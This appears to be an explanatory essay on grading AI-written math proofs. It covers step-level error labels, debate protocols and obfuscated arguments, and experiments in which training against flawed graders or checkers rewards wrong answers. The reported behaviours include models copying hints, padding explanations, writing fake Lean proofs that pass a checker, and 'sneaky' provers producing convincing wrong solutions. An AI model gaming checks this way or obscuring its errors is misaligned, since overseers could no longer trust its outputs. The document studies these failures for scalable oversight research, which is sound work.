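| Spread doubt | Is the whole much less certain than its weakest step? | No, steps 2 and 3 are safe once step 1 holds |

Step 1 is therefore the only doubtful step in Proof 3, and a grader that counts missing support as an error can identify it. But a good grader can supply the support itself. Call the ratios x, y and z. Their product is 1, so unless all three equal 1, one is above 1 and another below, say x > 1 > y. Replacing x and y by 1 and xy keeps the product and lowers the sum by (x − 1)(1 − y). After at most two such replacements, all the ratios are 1 and the sum is 3. Working this out shows the grader that some smoothing argument succeeds, but not whether the author had one.

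### How Hard2Verify labels a gap

Pandit and colleagues attach every label in Hard2Verify to a step, so their annotators fail the last step when the main argument of a proof misses a case. If the derivation of an intermediate result misses a case, the annotators fail the step that states the result and every step that depends on it.

The instructions illustrate this with a proof about all real numbers that treats positive and negative numbers separately. The positive case covers only integers, so the annotator must fail the step that concludes that case. The proof also leaves out zero, but the instructions don't mention this gap.

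In Proof 4, this rule places the first error at step 4. A grader that names step 3, where the author takes up the case c ≥ b and never returns to the other ordering, has found the flaw but gets no credit. Another grader might notice the missing case but judge every written step correct and answer −1, which counts as passing the proof. Neither grader prompt explains the rule.

It is also hard for a grader to reach an error at the very end without wrongly flagging an earlier step. The paper doesn't report how many flawed solutions have an omission as their first error, so the effect on the scores is unknown.

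The annotators treat some vague claims more generously. When a proof's author writes that a second case follows "by a similar argument", they must check whether the earlier argument carries over, and they can pass the step if it does. If they pass it, the label depends partly on mathematics that the author didn't write down, and a strict grader that flags the step as unsupported will be marked wrong. The rule covers only appeals to an argument already in the proof, so it wouldn't apply to Proof 3.

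Hard2Verify filtered out solutions with only a few long, dense steps, along with some defective ones, so overlong steps are rarer in the benchmark than in the models' original output. The filter removed 8 of Claude Sonnet 4's 80 solutions (10%) and 32 of the 160 from the stronger models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (20%). This could have raised or lowered first-error scores. Errors in dense steps are probably harder to notice, but a grader that does notice one has fewer steps to choose from, and even a random choice is right a third of the time in a flawed proof with three steps.

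Pandit and colleagues also examined Seed-OSS-36B's disagreements with the annotators and found that it repeatedly accepted partial or poorly justified claims. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that an equation held at a single point, then treated it as a polynomial identity whose coefficients had to match. That doesn't follow. For example, x² and 2x are equal at x = 2 but are different polynomials. Seed-OSS-36B marked the step correct without mentioning the generalization.

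In the other example, Claude Sonnet 4 had to cover every real α that isn't an even integer. It wrote α as an integer m plus a remainder β, but considered only odd m with β at least 2/3. The annotators objected that m could also be even with β below 1/3. They added that the solution used Weyl's equidistribution theorem, which concerns how the multiples of a number are spread, without stating the estimate it needed. Seed-OSS-36B accepted this step too.

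Both are omissions, but each can be traced to a specific step. For example, α = 0.1 refutes Claude's claim as quoted. The first-error score is right to count these as misses, since the format let the grader flag either step and it found nothing wrong. Two selected examples can't show how common this is, but Seed-OSS-36B accepted 63% of all the wrong steps in the benchmark.

### Long arguments that neither side can fault

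Doubt spread across the steps of an argument became a practical problem in research on debate, a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two debaters defend opposite answers before a judge who couldn't settle the question alone. If a debater who knows that the other side is wrong can point to the error, the judge doesn't have to follow the whole argument.

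In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano describe tests of this idea at OpenAI, in which people debated physics questions before human judges. Judges had to answer five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the debate problems would be hard for them. In each round the debaters stated claims and objected to their opponent's claims, and one disputed claim became the subject of the next round. Whoever won the last round won the debate.

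The researchers changed the rules several times to stop evasive and ambiguous answers, but then found a tactic they couldn't stop. A dishonest debater could build a long argument in which neither side could find the faulty step, even though both knew the right answer and therefore knew the argument was wrong. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, this was possible for every physics question they had been using. They give worked examples but no success rate.

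In Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration, two debaters argue about whether RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is practically impossible to factor, has any prime factors. The honest debater runs a test that shows the number is composite and proves that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks a suitable number X and claims that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but an opponent who could reliably tell which would be able to factor the number. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate, because a judge might see that factoring is much harder than checking the honest proof.

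A construction in plain logic shows how to dilute an error as far as one likes. Suppose a debater has to defend a false claim F. The debater picks a statement A that seems equally likely to be true or false, and claims both A and "if A, then F". One of the two is false, but nobody knows which. To support them, the debater picks two more such statements, B and C, and makes four claims:

| Claim | It is false if |
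|---|---|
| B ⇒ A | A is false and B is true |
| (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A | A is false and B is false |
| C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) | A is true and C is true |
| (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) | A is true and C is false |

The first two claims imply A, and the last two imply A ⇒ F. Exactly one of the four is false, and each has a one-in-four chance of being the false one. Every further round doubles the number of claims, so after ten rounds there are 1,024, each about 99.9% likely to be true, and together they prove something false.

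Asking the honest debater to point out the error doesn't help, because the truthful answer is that any given claim has a small chance of being wrong, and a dishonest debater can say the same about a long honest argument. In both cases, a claim the judge checks will almost always hold up. The judge will accept obfuscated arguments if the rule is to accept whenever nobody can show a flaw, and will reject honest ones if the opponent's insistence that there is a flaw is enough for rejection.

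Honest arguments were also hard to judge because they contained many claims. In two of Barnes and Christiano's examples, about 30 claims covered less than half of the honest argument. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single claim, a requirement Barnes and Christiano considered probably unreasonable.

A written proof is easier to check than a debate because the grader has every line, whereas a debate follows only one path through an argument that may be too large to write down. Barnes and Christiano note that with enough computation to check every step, one could drop the debate, have both sides write out their arguments and run a checker over them. The argument about RSA-2048 would also fail as a proof, since it gives no support for its claim that no factor lies below X. The difficulty remains for proofs in which each step has support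 that looks adequate but the grader is still slightly unsure of every step.

### Doubting an argument without finding the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) removes the need for the critic to find the flaw. One debater, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, only assigns probabilities to them. The prover then picks a subclaim and states whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right. The next round is about that subclaim, and a human judgement decides the last round.

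The prover earns a reward in proportion to the estimator's error, but only if the prover gets the direction of the error right. Before the last round there is no human judgement to measure the error against, so the protocol compares the probability the estimator gave a claim earlier with the probability implied by its estimates for the subclaims.

Suppose the prover's argument has 20 steps, and both sides know that exactly one is false but not which. The estimator gives each step 95%. If the prover picks a step and claims that 95% is too low, and a judge then settles whether the step is true, the prover's expected reward is

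0.95 × 0.05 − 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.

Claiming that 95% is too high earns nothing on average either. The estimator can also state how the steps are related, in this case that exactly one is false. It can then give the whole argument a probability of zero without identifying which step is false.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that against any dishonest prover there is an estimator that wins on average, without much more computation than the prover uses. An honest prover is sure of a positive expected reward only under stronger assumptions. It must be able to answer every subclaim correctly, and its argument must be *stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε,

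probability that the conclusion changes ≤ ρε.

Their example is the claim that most studies of a drug find it effective, when two thirds of them do. Making this claim false with certainty requires reversing a sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of the favourable ones. Choosing these at random reverses each favourable study with probability 1/4, so ρ is 4 regardless of the number of studies.

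Most proofs are far less stable. If a proof needs all 20 of its steps, making one random step false changes any given step with probability 1/20 but always invalidates the conclusion, so ρ is 20. With d rounds, training needs on the order of ρᵈ debates to get a useful signal, while choosing among q subclaims at random needs about qᵈ. The method therefore loses its advantage when every step is necessary, because ρ then equals q. The bound on the estimator's computation also contains a factor of 2^(3q), about 10¹⁸ for 20 subclaims, so a long proof would need several rounds with only a few subclaims each.

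If the only argument the prover can find is unstable, the protocol rejects it even when it is correct. This protects against false acceptance, but it would also reject many valid proofs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite mathematical proofs as an example of claims that may depend very precisely on their parts. They suggest having Lean check the mathematical claims and using debate for the less exact ones.

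The guarantee holds on average over many questions, not for each one, and the paper reports no experiments with language models. Its proof that a suitable estimator exists relies on a procedure that nobody could run, because it needs the right answers. The main theorem of an earlier version was wrong because its definition of stability contained a mistake. Three researchers found and corrected the mistake, and they are now co-authors.

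A proof grader could still do the estimator's job by reporting a probability for the whole proof as well as one for each step. If twenty steps each have a 97% chance of being correct and their errors are independent, the whole proof has about a 54% chance, which a grader that simply passed all twenty steps would not show. This works only if the probabilities are accurate and account for how the errors are related.

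### Asking for support

A simpler remedy is to count every unsupported claim as a failure. This catches Proof 3, but it can also fail terse proofs that any mathematician would accept. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) describes this problem in its own grader, ProofGrader. When an author omits a trivial step or mislabels a point, the grader may treat a long chain of later steps as unproven. The solution then gets a very low score, although human graders would give it high partial credit.

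Human graders also need a limit on the gaps they accept. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) told its judges how many omissions and mistakes a correct proof could contain, to keep them from grading too strictly. Judges could abstain if a solution was too complex or convoluted. A grader trained on such labels learns one particular tolerance for gaps, and its training data may include few of the arguments that people find hardest to judge.

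The essay *The Inferences We Make Along the Way* discusses a problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad that illustrates a harmless gap. A polynomial P of degree n has real coefficients, no repeated roots and a nonzero constant term. Every divisor of P of degree k, where k is less than n, has at least one zero coefficient. The task is to prove that P has a nonreal root.

Most solutions begin by reducing the problem to n = k + 1, and justify this only by remarking that one can take a subset of the roots. The essay gives the full argument. Suppose all roots of P are real, and let Q be the polynomial with k + 1 of them as its roots. Q also has real coefficients, no repeated roots and a nonzero constant term. Any divisor of Q of degree k also divides P, so it has a zero coefficient. Q must then have a nonreal root by the case n = k + 1, which is a contradiction.

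The short version omits about as much as Proof 3 does, but it specifies which object to construct, and the remaining checks are routine. The phrase "a standard smoothing argument" does not specify what to smooth, and one of the choices fails. A reasonable rule would accept a gap if the text determines how to fill it. Graders could still disagree about whether it does, as the experts did about First Proof's 8B, which most passed although many found parts vague.

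### Asking for more detail

A grader can also demand an expansion before it decides, but it matters who writes the expansion. Sun's grader elaborates the steps itself, and a strong grader that does this may end up proving the theorem for the author. If Proof 3's author has to explain the smoothing argument instead, and chooses to smooth the variables, the explanation replaces the vague step with a false claim that the triple (4, 1, 40) refutes and a grader can flag.

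An author model could also invent an argument that it didn't have when it wrote the proof. Barnes and Christiano's rules for debate guard against this kind of invention with cross-examination. A copy of the debater is saved when it makes a statement, and the opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy doesn't know how the debate continued, so it can't adapt its answer. Since people can't be copied, the human experiments could use a teammate who had seen the transcript only up to that point. With a language model, one could ask several copies to explain the same phrase. If some smooth the ratios and others the variables, the phrase had no fixed meaning.

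Expanding steps into more detail helps less when doubt is spread across many of them, because it also creates more steps. If each of the 20 steps the grader is 97% sure of becomes three, the grader must be more than 99% sure of each new step for its confidence in the whole proof to rise. At 99.5% per step, the chance that all 60 are right rises from 54% to 74%, but at 98% it falls to 30%.

### Asking for structure

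Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist, has long argued that authors should write proofs in a form that exposes gaps. He turned to this form, according to his note on *How to Write a Proof*, because in ordinary prose he could no longer keep track of what he had proved. Lamport (2011), in *How to Write a 21st Century Proof*, applies the method to a textbook proof by Michael Spivak. The theorem is that a function f increases on an interval if its derivative is positive there. Spivak takes two points a < b in the interval and uses the Mean Value Theorem to find an x between them with

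f′(x) = (f(b) − f(a)) / (b − a).

The left side is positive, so f(b) > f(a).

In Lamport's format, every step has a number and a short proof that names the facts it uses. The last step must be "Q.E.D.", with a proof that the preceding steps establish the theorem. Rewriting Spivak's four-sentence proof this way exposes two problems. The first sentence asserts that the interval has two different points, which may be false because the book's definition allows an interval to consist of one point. The proof also never explains why f(b) > f(a) proves the theorem. A new opening step fixes both problems: by the definition of an increasing function, it suffices to assume that a < b are points in the interval and prove f(b) > f(a).

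The Q.E.D. step helps when a proof omits a case. In Proof 4, the author would have to justify the Q.E.D. step by citing step 3, which assumes c ≥ b. The grader could then reject a written inference, whereas Hard2Verify's annotators mark the last step wrong only by convention.

Lamport also advises authors to imagine a curious child who asks "Why?" after every assertion. In the repaired proof, the child would ask why the Mean Value Theorem applies. The theorem requires f to be continuous, which follows from an earlier theorem that the proof never mentions. The author can then divide that step into steps 2.1, 2.2 and 2.3, which readers can skip if they don't need the detail. This method should also help with overlong steps.

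Lamport adjusts the level of detail in a proof to the reader when writing for others, but when checking his own work he adds more wherever he has the slightest doubt. His first structured version of Spivak's proof takes about 40% more vertical space than the original. He claims that structure lets an author who does the hard work avoid errors, not that it guarantees correctness.

A grader that insisted on this form would fail Spivak's proof, which mathematicians have no trouble following. Lamport wouldn't normally structure such a short proof for experienced readers. In *Computer-Hindered Verification (Humans Can Do It Too)*, he writes that making proofs easier to write inevitably makes it easier to prove something false. Mathematicians have mostly kept to prose. In a later note on *How to Write a 21st Century Proof*, Lamport recalls that the audience at his talk listened calmly but wasn't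 ready to try the method.

The objection to the extra writing is weaker when the author is a language model, which only has to generate more tokens. The nearest evidence that structure helps graders is the gain that Barkallah and colleagues got from rewriting proofs as self-contained modules. But a second model restructured those proofs after they were finished, and it may have repaired or damaged them. No published test appears to compare graders on prose and structured proofs written by the same model. A model could also follow the structured format without adding content, for example by justifying a step with "by step 1 and a standard argument".

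### Changing the words and keeping the mathematics

One would test whether vagueness fools graders by changing a proof's wording without changing its mathematics. MathArena's *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) does this for style. A model rewrites a proof in a prescribed style, for instance without restating the problem or repeating ideas. It must keep every claim at the same level of rigor, without correcting anything. The quality of the proof therefore stays the same, so a systematic change in grades suggests that style biases the grader. This design can't test vagueness because the instructions hold rigor and completeness fixed.

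No published experiment appears to vary vagueness while holding the mathematics fixed. One obstacle is that removing the justification from a valid proof may make it invalid, which changes the correct verdict. Flawed proofs largely avoid this problem because they are already invalid. Proof 2 fails because it claims "By symmetry, S = T". Replacing its last two steps with "By symmetry, S ≥ 3" removes the false equation but doesn't improve the proof. A grader that looks for a false statement can refute the original at (1, 2, 3) but finds nothing to refute in the vaguer version.

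An experiment could make many such pairs and give both versions to the same grader in all three output formats. If localization works mainly by making the grader look for something false to quote, blurring the error should increase false acceptances more under first-error localization than under a whole-proof verdict. The test would also need to include terse proofs that experts accept, to show how many a grader rejects when it treats every vague step as an error.

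## Training a model against a grader that checks steps

A test on a fixed set of proofs measures how often a grader errs on those proofs. During training, each update makes the author model more likely to write the kinds of proof that the grader passes. A kind of error that the grader misses can therefore be rare in the test set but common in the trained model's proofs.

### How a one per cent error can grow

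Suppose a grader accepts every valid proof and rejects every flawed one except those with a certain hidden gap. Suppose also that training makes all accepted proofs more common by the same factor until the model writes only accepted proofs.

| | Valid | Flawed, caught | Flawed, passed | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier problem, before | 5% | 94% | 1% | 1% |
| Easier problem, after | 83% | 0% | 17% | 100% |
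| Harder problem, before | 0.1% | 98.9% | 1% | 1% |
| Harder problem, after | 9% | 0% | 91% | 100% |

The grader does not change during training. It rarely accepts an invalid proof, and at the start it looks equally reliable on both problems. On the harder problem, however, the invalid proofs it accepts outnumber valid proofs ten to one, and the model learns mostly to write those invalid proofs. The ratio of valid to wrongly accepted proofs can also shift during training, because the grader gives both the same reward.

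### Checking two digits out of twelve

Moya and colleagues observed such a shift in a small language model. The model has to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits. For example, if 1 becomes 21 and 2 becomes 12, 112212 becomes 212112122112. The checker tests only the last pair. Every prompt also contains a hint that ends in the right pair but has an earlier mistake, so copying the hint earns full reward.

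The researchers first trained the model, Qwen2-0.5B, on examples of solving the task, copying the hint, and giving answers that the checker rejects. They then ran 20 rounds of reinforcement learning. The table shows results on test prompts, averaged over five runs for the trained versions.

| | Accepted | Correct | Accepted but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% | 39.1% |
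| Rewarded by the checker alone | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| With audits of every accepted answer | 98.9% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| With audits of a quarter of them | 99.5% | 95.2% | 4.4% |

If p is the share of answers accepted and q is the share of those that are wrong, the share of correct answers is p(1 − q). Training pushes up p and ignores q. Correctness falls whenever

p · q′ > (1 − q) · p′,

where the primes denote rates of change. The left side is the correctness lost as accepted answers shift towards wrong ones, and the right side is the correctness gained from having more answers accepted.

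Moya and colleagues identify two forces that can raise q. First, the more common kind of accepted answer has more influence on each update. Second, the features that distinguish correct answers from rejected ones may favour accepted errors even more. In proofs, a polished layout might be such a feature.

Errors that the grader accepts don't always displace correct answers. In simulations, correctness kept rising when errors made up 10% of accepted answers at the start, rose and then fell when they made up 30%, and fell throughout when they made up 50%. In the language model experiment, copying was already more common than solving when reinforcement learning began, so the experiment doesn't show an initially rare error becoming common.

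An audit reveals whether an accepted answer is correct, and training then steers the model away from the errors found. Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers took only 72 labels per run and kept most of the benefit. Moya and colleagues designed a correction meant to leave the overall acceptance rate unchanged, but a simpler one that only penalizes audited errors led to equal accuracy.

They also prove that the checker's own records can't replace audits. If the checker accepts two kinds of answer, its records look the same whichever kind is wrong. Someone who reads the answers and understands the task can tell which kind is wrong, but that person is supplying the extra information an audit provides.

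### Explanations that cite too much

The twelve-digit checker does not check how the model reached its answer. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) studies graders that score a model's reasons, which is closer to checking the steps of a proof. The model in that paper explains the decisions of an authorization gate, a list of rules that allows or blocks an AI agent's request. Each decision depends on ten features, such as the user's role and whether a message contains credentials.

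The features have only 124,416 combinations, so a program can find every set of features that forces a given decision. A *minimal sufficient reason* is a set that forces the decision but would no longer do so without any one of its features. The exact score of an explanation is

2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of cited features that belong to some minimal sufficient reason, and R is the share of the best-matching one that the explanation cites. There are also penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision.

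One explanation from late in training cited eight features, only three of which mattered. Its R is 1 and its P is 3/8, so its exact score is 0.55. A grader that checks only whether the cited features are enough to determine the decision gives it full marks, because adding features to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient.

Arunkumar and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B for 150 steps against the exact score, and separately against versions of the score with one part broken. They also measured how often each broken version gives the higher score to the worse of two prepared explanations, counting ties as half. They first ran this test before training, but the figures below come from a later round, run after these models had been trained. Before training, the model had an exact score of 0.731 on held-out gates. Where the table gives two values, they come from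 two runs.

| Grader used in training | Prefers the worse explanation | Exact score after training | Features cited, early → late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact score | 0% | 0.838, 0.905 | 5.3 → 3.9, 4.0 → 3.8 |
| Checks only that the reasons are sufficient | 21% | 0.667, 0.639 | 6.0 → 7.5, 5.1 → 8.6 |
| Uses R and ignores P | 19% | 0.692 | 6.1 → 7.4 |
| Checks only the stated decision | 45% | 0.714 | 6.2 → 4.6 |
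| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 19% | 0.678, 0.648 | 5.8 → 4.3, 3.9 → 4.5 |
| Lacks one of the gate's rules | 7% | 0.875, 0.840 | 5.0 → 3.3, 4.1 → 4.5 |
| Uses a language model to list the cited features | 9% | 0.865 | 5.3 → 4.2 |

Training against either of the two graders that don't penalize irrelevant features led the model to add them. In one run, the trained model scored 0.940 on held-out gates under the sufficiency grader, but its exact score had fallen to 0.667. Its explanations contained slightly fewer words than before, so a length check would have missed the added features.

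The paper stresses that graders that overrate explanations do more damage than those that underrate them. This holds per unit of ranking error that reaches the model through its updates, but in total the noisy grader did about as much harm as the sufficiency grader. The more important difference in practice is that the noisy grader reported scores below the true ones, which would prompt a developer to investigate, whereas the sufficiency grader reported near-perfect results.

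The grader with a missing rule scored explanations far too low, but this did little harm because training compares explanations with each other and the grader mostly ranked them correctly. The grader that checked only the decision gave every explanation in the group the same reward in 137 of 150 training steps, so the model learned nothing from those steps.

In ten further runs with different software and settings, training against the sufficiency grader always gave a lower exact score than training against the exact grader. The drop was smaller, between 0.017 and 0.096 compared with about 0.22 in the original runs, and several tests failed to explain why it was smaller. The direction of the effect therefore looks more reliable than its size.

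The comparison with proofs has limits, because an irrelevant true statement doesn't make a proof invalid the way an irrelevant feature makes an explanation worse. Also, the language model in the last row of the table only listed which features an explanation cited, and a formula did the scoring, so its good result is little evidence of how well models judge mathematical reasoning.

The way Arunkumar and colleagues tested their graders does carry over to proofs. Their test texts included explanations that deliberately cited every feature, although the untrained model might seldom write one. Researchers could similarly test a proof grader on pairs in which one proof has been padded or made vague.

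### Cleaner rewards, but fewer of them

A very strict grader can also leave the model with nothing to learn from, by failing every proof in a group. The error rates that Mahdavi and colleagues found for gpt-oss-120B show the trade-off. Suppose 10% of an author model's proofs are valid, it writes eight per problem, and the grader's errors are independent:

| | Whole-proof verdict | Every step must pass |
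|---|---|---|
| False acceptance | 8% | 1% |
| False rejection | 21% | 64% |
| Share of accepted proofs that are valid | 52% | 80% |
| Groups of eight with no accepted proof | 27% | 69% |

Judging every step makes the accepted proofs much more trustworthy, but more than two thirds of the groups provide no training signal. Generating more proofs per problem can compensate for this. These figures describe only the start of training. As the model learns to avoid the errors that the grader catches, its accepted proofs will increasingly contain errors that the grader misses.

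### Adding up step scores

When a process reward model supplies the reward, the training method has to combine its step scores. The paper on DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 reasoning model, lists process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) notes this and also cites the paper on the risk that a model learns to game a neural network's scores.

Reinforcement learning normally credits a step with the sum of its own score and all later scores. Cheng and colleagues tried this on Qwen models with up to 7 billion parameters, using a process reward model trained on PRM800K. Training collapsed almost immediately because the model learned to plan and then not solve the problem. In one logged response, three planning steps scored well and the six solution steps that followed had mixed scores. The planning steps received credits of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82,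 while every solution step received negative credit.

Their alternative uses the minimum step score. If step w has the lowest score, every step up to and including w is credited with that score, and later steps get zero. In practice they use a smoothed version. This version made all nine steps of the same response less likely, with the largest reduction at the first incorrect step. Training no longer collapsed, and the models did about as well as models rewarded for right answers, with 30% as many training steps. The best model also had its answers checked on a small part of the data.

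A small example shows how the choice of rule changes what a model has reason to write. Each step gets a score between 0 and 1:

| Solution | Step scores | Sum | Mean | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful and valid | 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 | 3.4 | **0.85** | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| One bad step | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 | 2.8 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Same, plus six trivial steps at 1.0 | as above, then 1.0 six times | **8.8** | **0.88** | 0.10 | 0.07 |
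| One vague step | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 | **0.82** | **0.82** |

Adding trivial steps to a flawed solution raises both the sum and the mean of its step scores. Every extra step adds to the sum, and the easy steps dilute the bad one in the mean. Padding doesn't raise the minimum or the product, but both give a single vague step a higher score than a careful solution. Writing out more steps can lower the minimum but not raise it, so training can reward a model for packing its argument into one plausible sentence.

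Requiring every step to pass amounts to taking the minimum of yes-or-no step scores. This rule should therefore resist padding better than it resists merging, unless the grader also fails steps that leave too much out.

Cheng and colleagues saw models cut their responses to a single step, or to none. They changed the baseline used to compare responses partly to prevent one-step responses, so these cases don't show that the minimum itself causes models to merge steps. They also found that the program checking final answers sometimes accepted long, highly repetitive responses, and that rewarding these could ruin training within five updates.

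In formal mathematics, a program can check the steps exactly. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) rewards individual proof commands, using the first error that Lean reports to decide which ones count as wrong. The software around the proof assistant can still have loopholes. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) reports that its model learned to write fake Lean proofs that passed an open-source checking pipeline. The team added a program that inspects the structure of each proof and resumed from training step 80, which largely suppressed the cheating.

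### When a stricter checker makes a difference

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of the checker by training the same model twice on puzzles about trains and changing only the checker. The model sees which trains go east and has to state a general rule, such as "trains with a red car go east". A weak checker tests only whether the answer labels the given trains correctly, so the model can pass by listing the eastbound ones. A stricter checker renames the trains and cars and tests the answer again, so a list of names fails while a general rule still passes.

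With the weak checker, the gap between the two tests began to grow midway through training and kept widening, while with the strict checker it stayed near zero. Renaming is an unusually good check because it doesn't reject valid rules, whereas stricter proof graders usually reject more valid proofs.

Some of GPT-5's shortcuts also looked like general rules but only listed particular cars. Helff and colleagues suggest that training may encourage this, but the examples come from a finished model, so they can't show when or why the behavior arose.

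A similar experiment with computer programs had a different result. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) trained a small coding model on 250 tasks, rewarding it with either the original tests, about three per task, or about a hundred newer ones. The original tests inflated the reward by about eight percentage points. Roughly half of the accepted programs that failed the newer tests were wrong, and the rest failed because of problems with the tests.

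But these wrongly rewarded programs did not become more common over 400 training steps, or when Zhang doubled the length of training. On held-out tasks, the models trained with the two sets of tests differed by only 0.2 points. The untrained model already made the same mistakes, so training seems to have rewarded existing errors without teaching the model to make them more often.

The kind of error may explain part of the difference. Copying a hint or listing the trains works on every problem, so each success reinforces the same habit. The wrong programs were mostly genuine attempts at different tasks, and in the largest category all 55 were distinct. The models were also small and the training short. If the kind of error does matter, the errors to worry about in a proof grader are those that a model can repeat across many theorems. For example, a model can write "by a standard argument"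 in many proofs, but it usually can't reuse a miscalculated coefficient.

### Training for solutions that others can check

The author model's writing can also become harder to check when no grader evaluates its reasoning. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-4-family models on grade-school math problems, rewarding only correct final answers. The models became more accurate, but people working under a time limit found their solutions harder to judge.

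The researchers, then at OpenAI, tried to prevent this with a game. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct. A larger model, the prover, is told to be either "helpful" or "sneaky":

- In the helpful role, it earns the most for a correct solution that convinces the verifier.
- In the sneaky role, it earns the most for an incorrect one that does.

In each round, the verifier trains on solutions from earlier provers, and then the prover trains against it. So the verifier keeps learning from new attempts to fool it, unlike the fixed graders in the experiments above.

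Over the training rounds, the verifier became harder to fool, and people judged the helpful solutions more accurately. The model gave correct answers more often than it had at the start, but less often than with training for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall a *legibility tax*. Later rounds recovered part of it.

The sneaky solutions are direct evidence that training can make errors harder to locate. As training went on, GPT-4, judging the solutions step by step, rated them as increasingly correct, although their final answers were still wrong. People also got worse at spotting them. However, the researchers deliberately rewarded the model for being wrong and convincing. An ordinary author model isn't deliberately trained this way, but a grader that misses certain errors can also reward it for wrong, convincing solutions.

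The game is also hard to transfer to proofs because it needs an answer key to tell whether a sneaky solution is wrong. For a proof, someone would have to read it, use a trusted checker, or plant a known error in a valid argument.

### Does training make proofs vaguer?

No published experiment appears to have measured whether proofs become vaguer when a model trains against a grader that must identify a faulty step. There is reason to expect that they would, because stating an error vaguely raises the reward if the grader rejects false statements more reliably than vague ones. This can happen without any intent to hide errors, since training favours whichever versions pass.

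The experiments in this section measured changes related to vagueness, such as padded explanations, missing solutions and subtler mistakes. The closest is the loss of legibility that Kirchner and colleagues found, but it was not caused by a step-level grader. A grader that treats missing support as an error could instead teach the model to write out more of its reasoning.

Shao and colleagues used a model grader to train DeepSeekMath-V2 to write proofs, and *QED-Nano* (2026) trained a small proof-writing model on scores from a model grader with a marking scheme. Neither compares a grader that localizes errors with one that gives only a whole-proof verdict. Kong and colleagues compared rewards with and without a check of the grader's reasons, but they used those rewards to train the grader itself.

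A proper comparison would train two copies of one author model on the same theorems, each against a different grader. The graders would be set to reject the same share of valid proofs at the start, because otherwise a difference in strictness could be mistaken for an effect of localization. At several points in training, experts who don't know which grader was used would read a sample of the accepted proofs, count the invalid ones, and note whether the fault was a false statement or a missing argument.

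Reading 50 accepted proofs from each model at three points in training would add up to 300 proofs. If each took 90 minutes, as a first reading did for Hard2Verify, the work would take experts 450 hours, a little less than that benchmark required.
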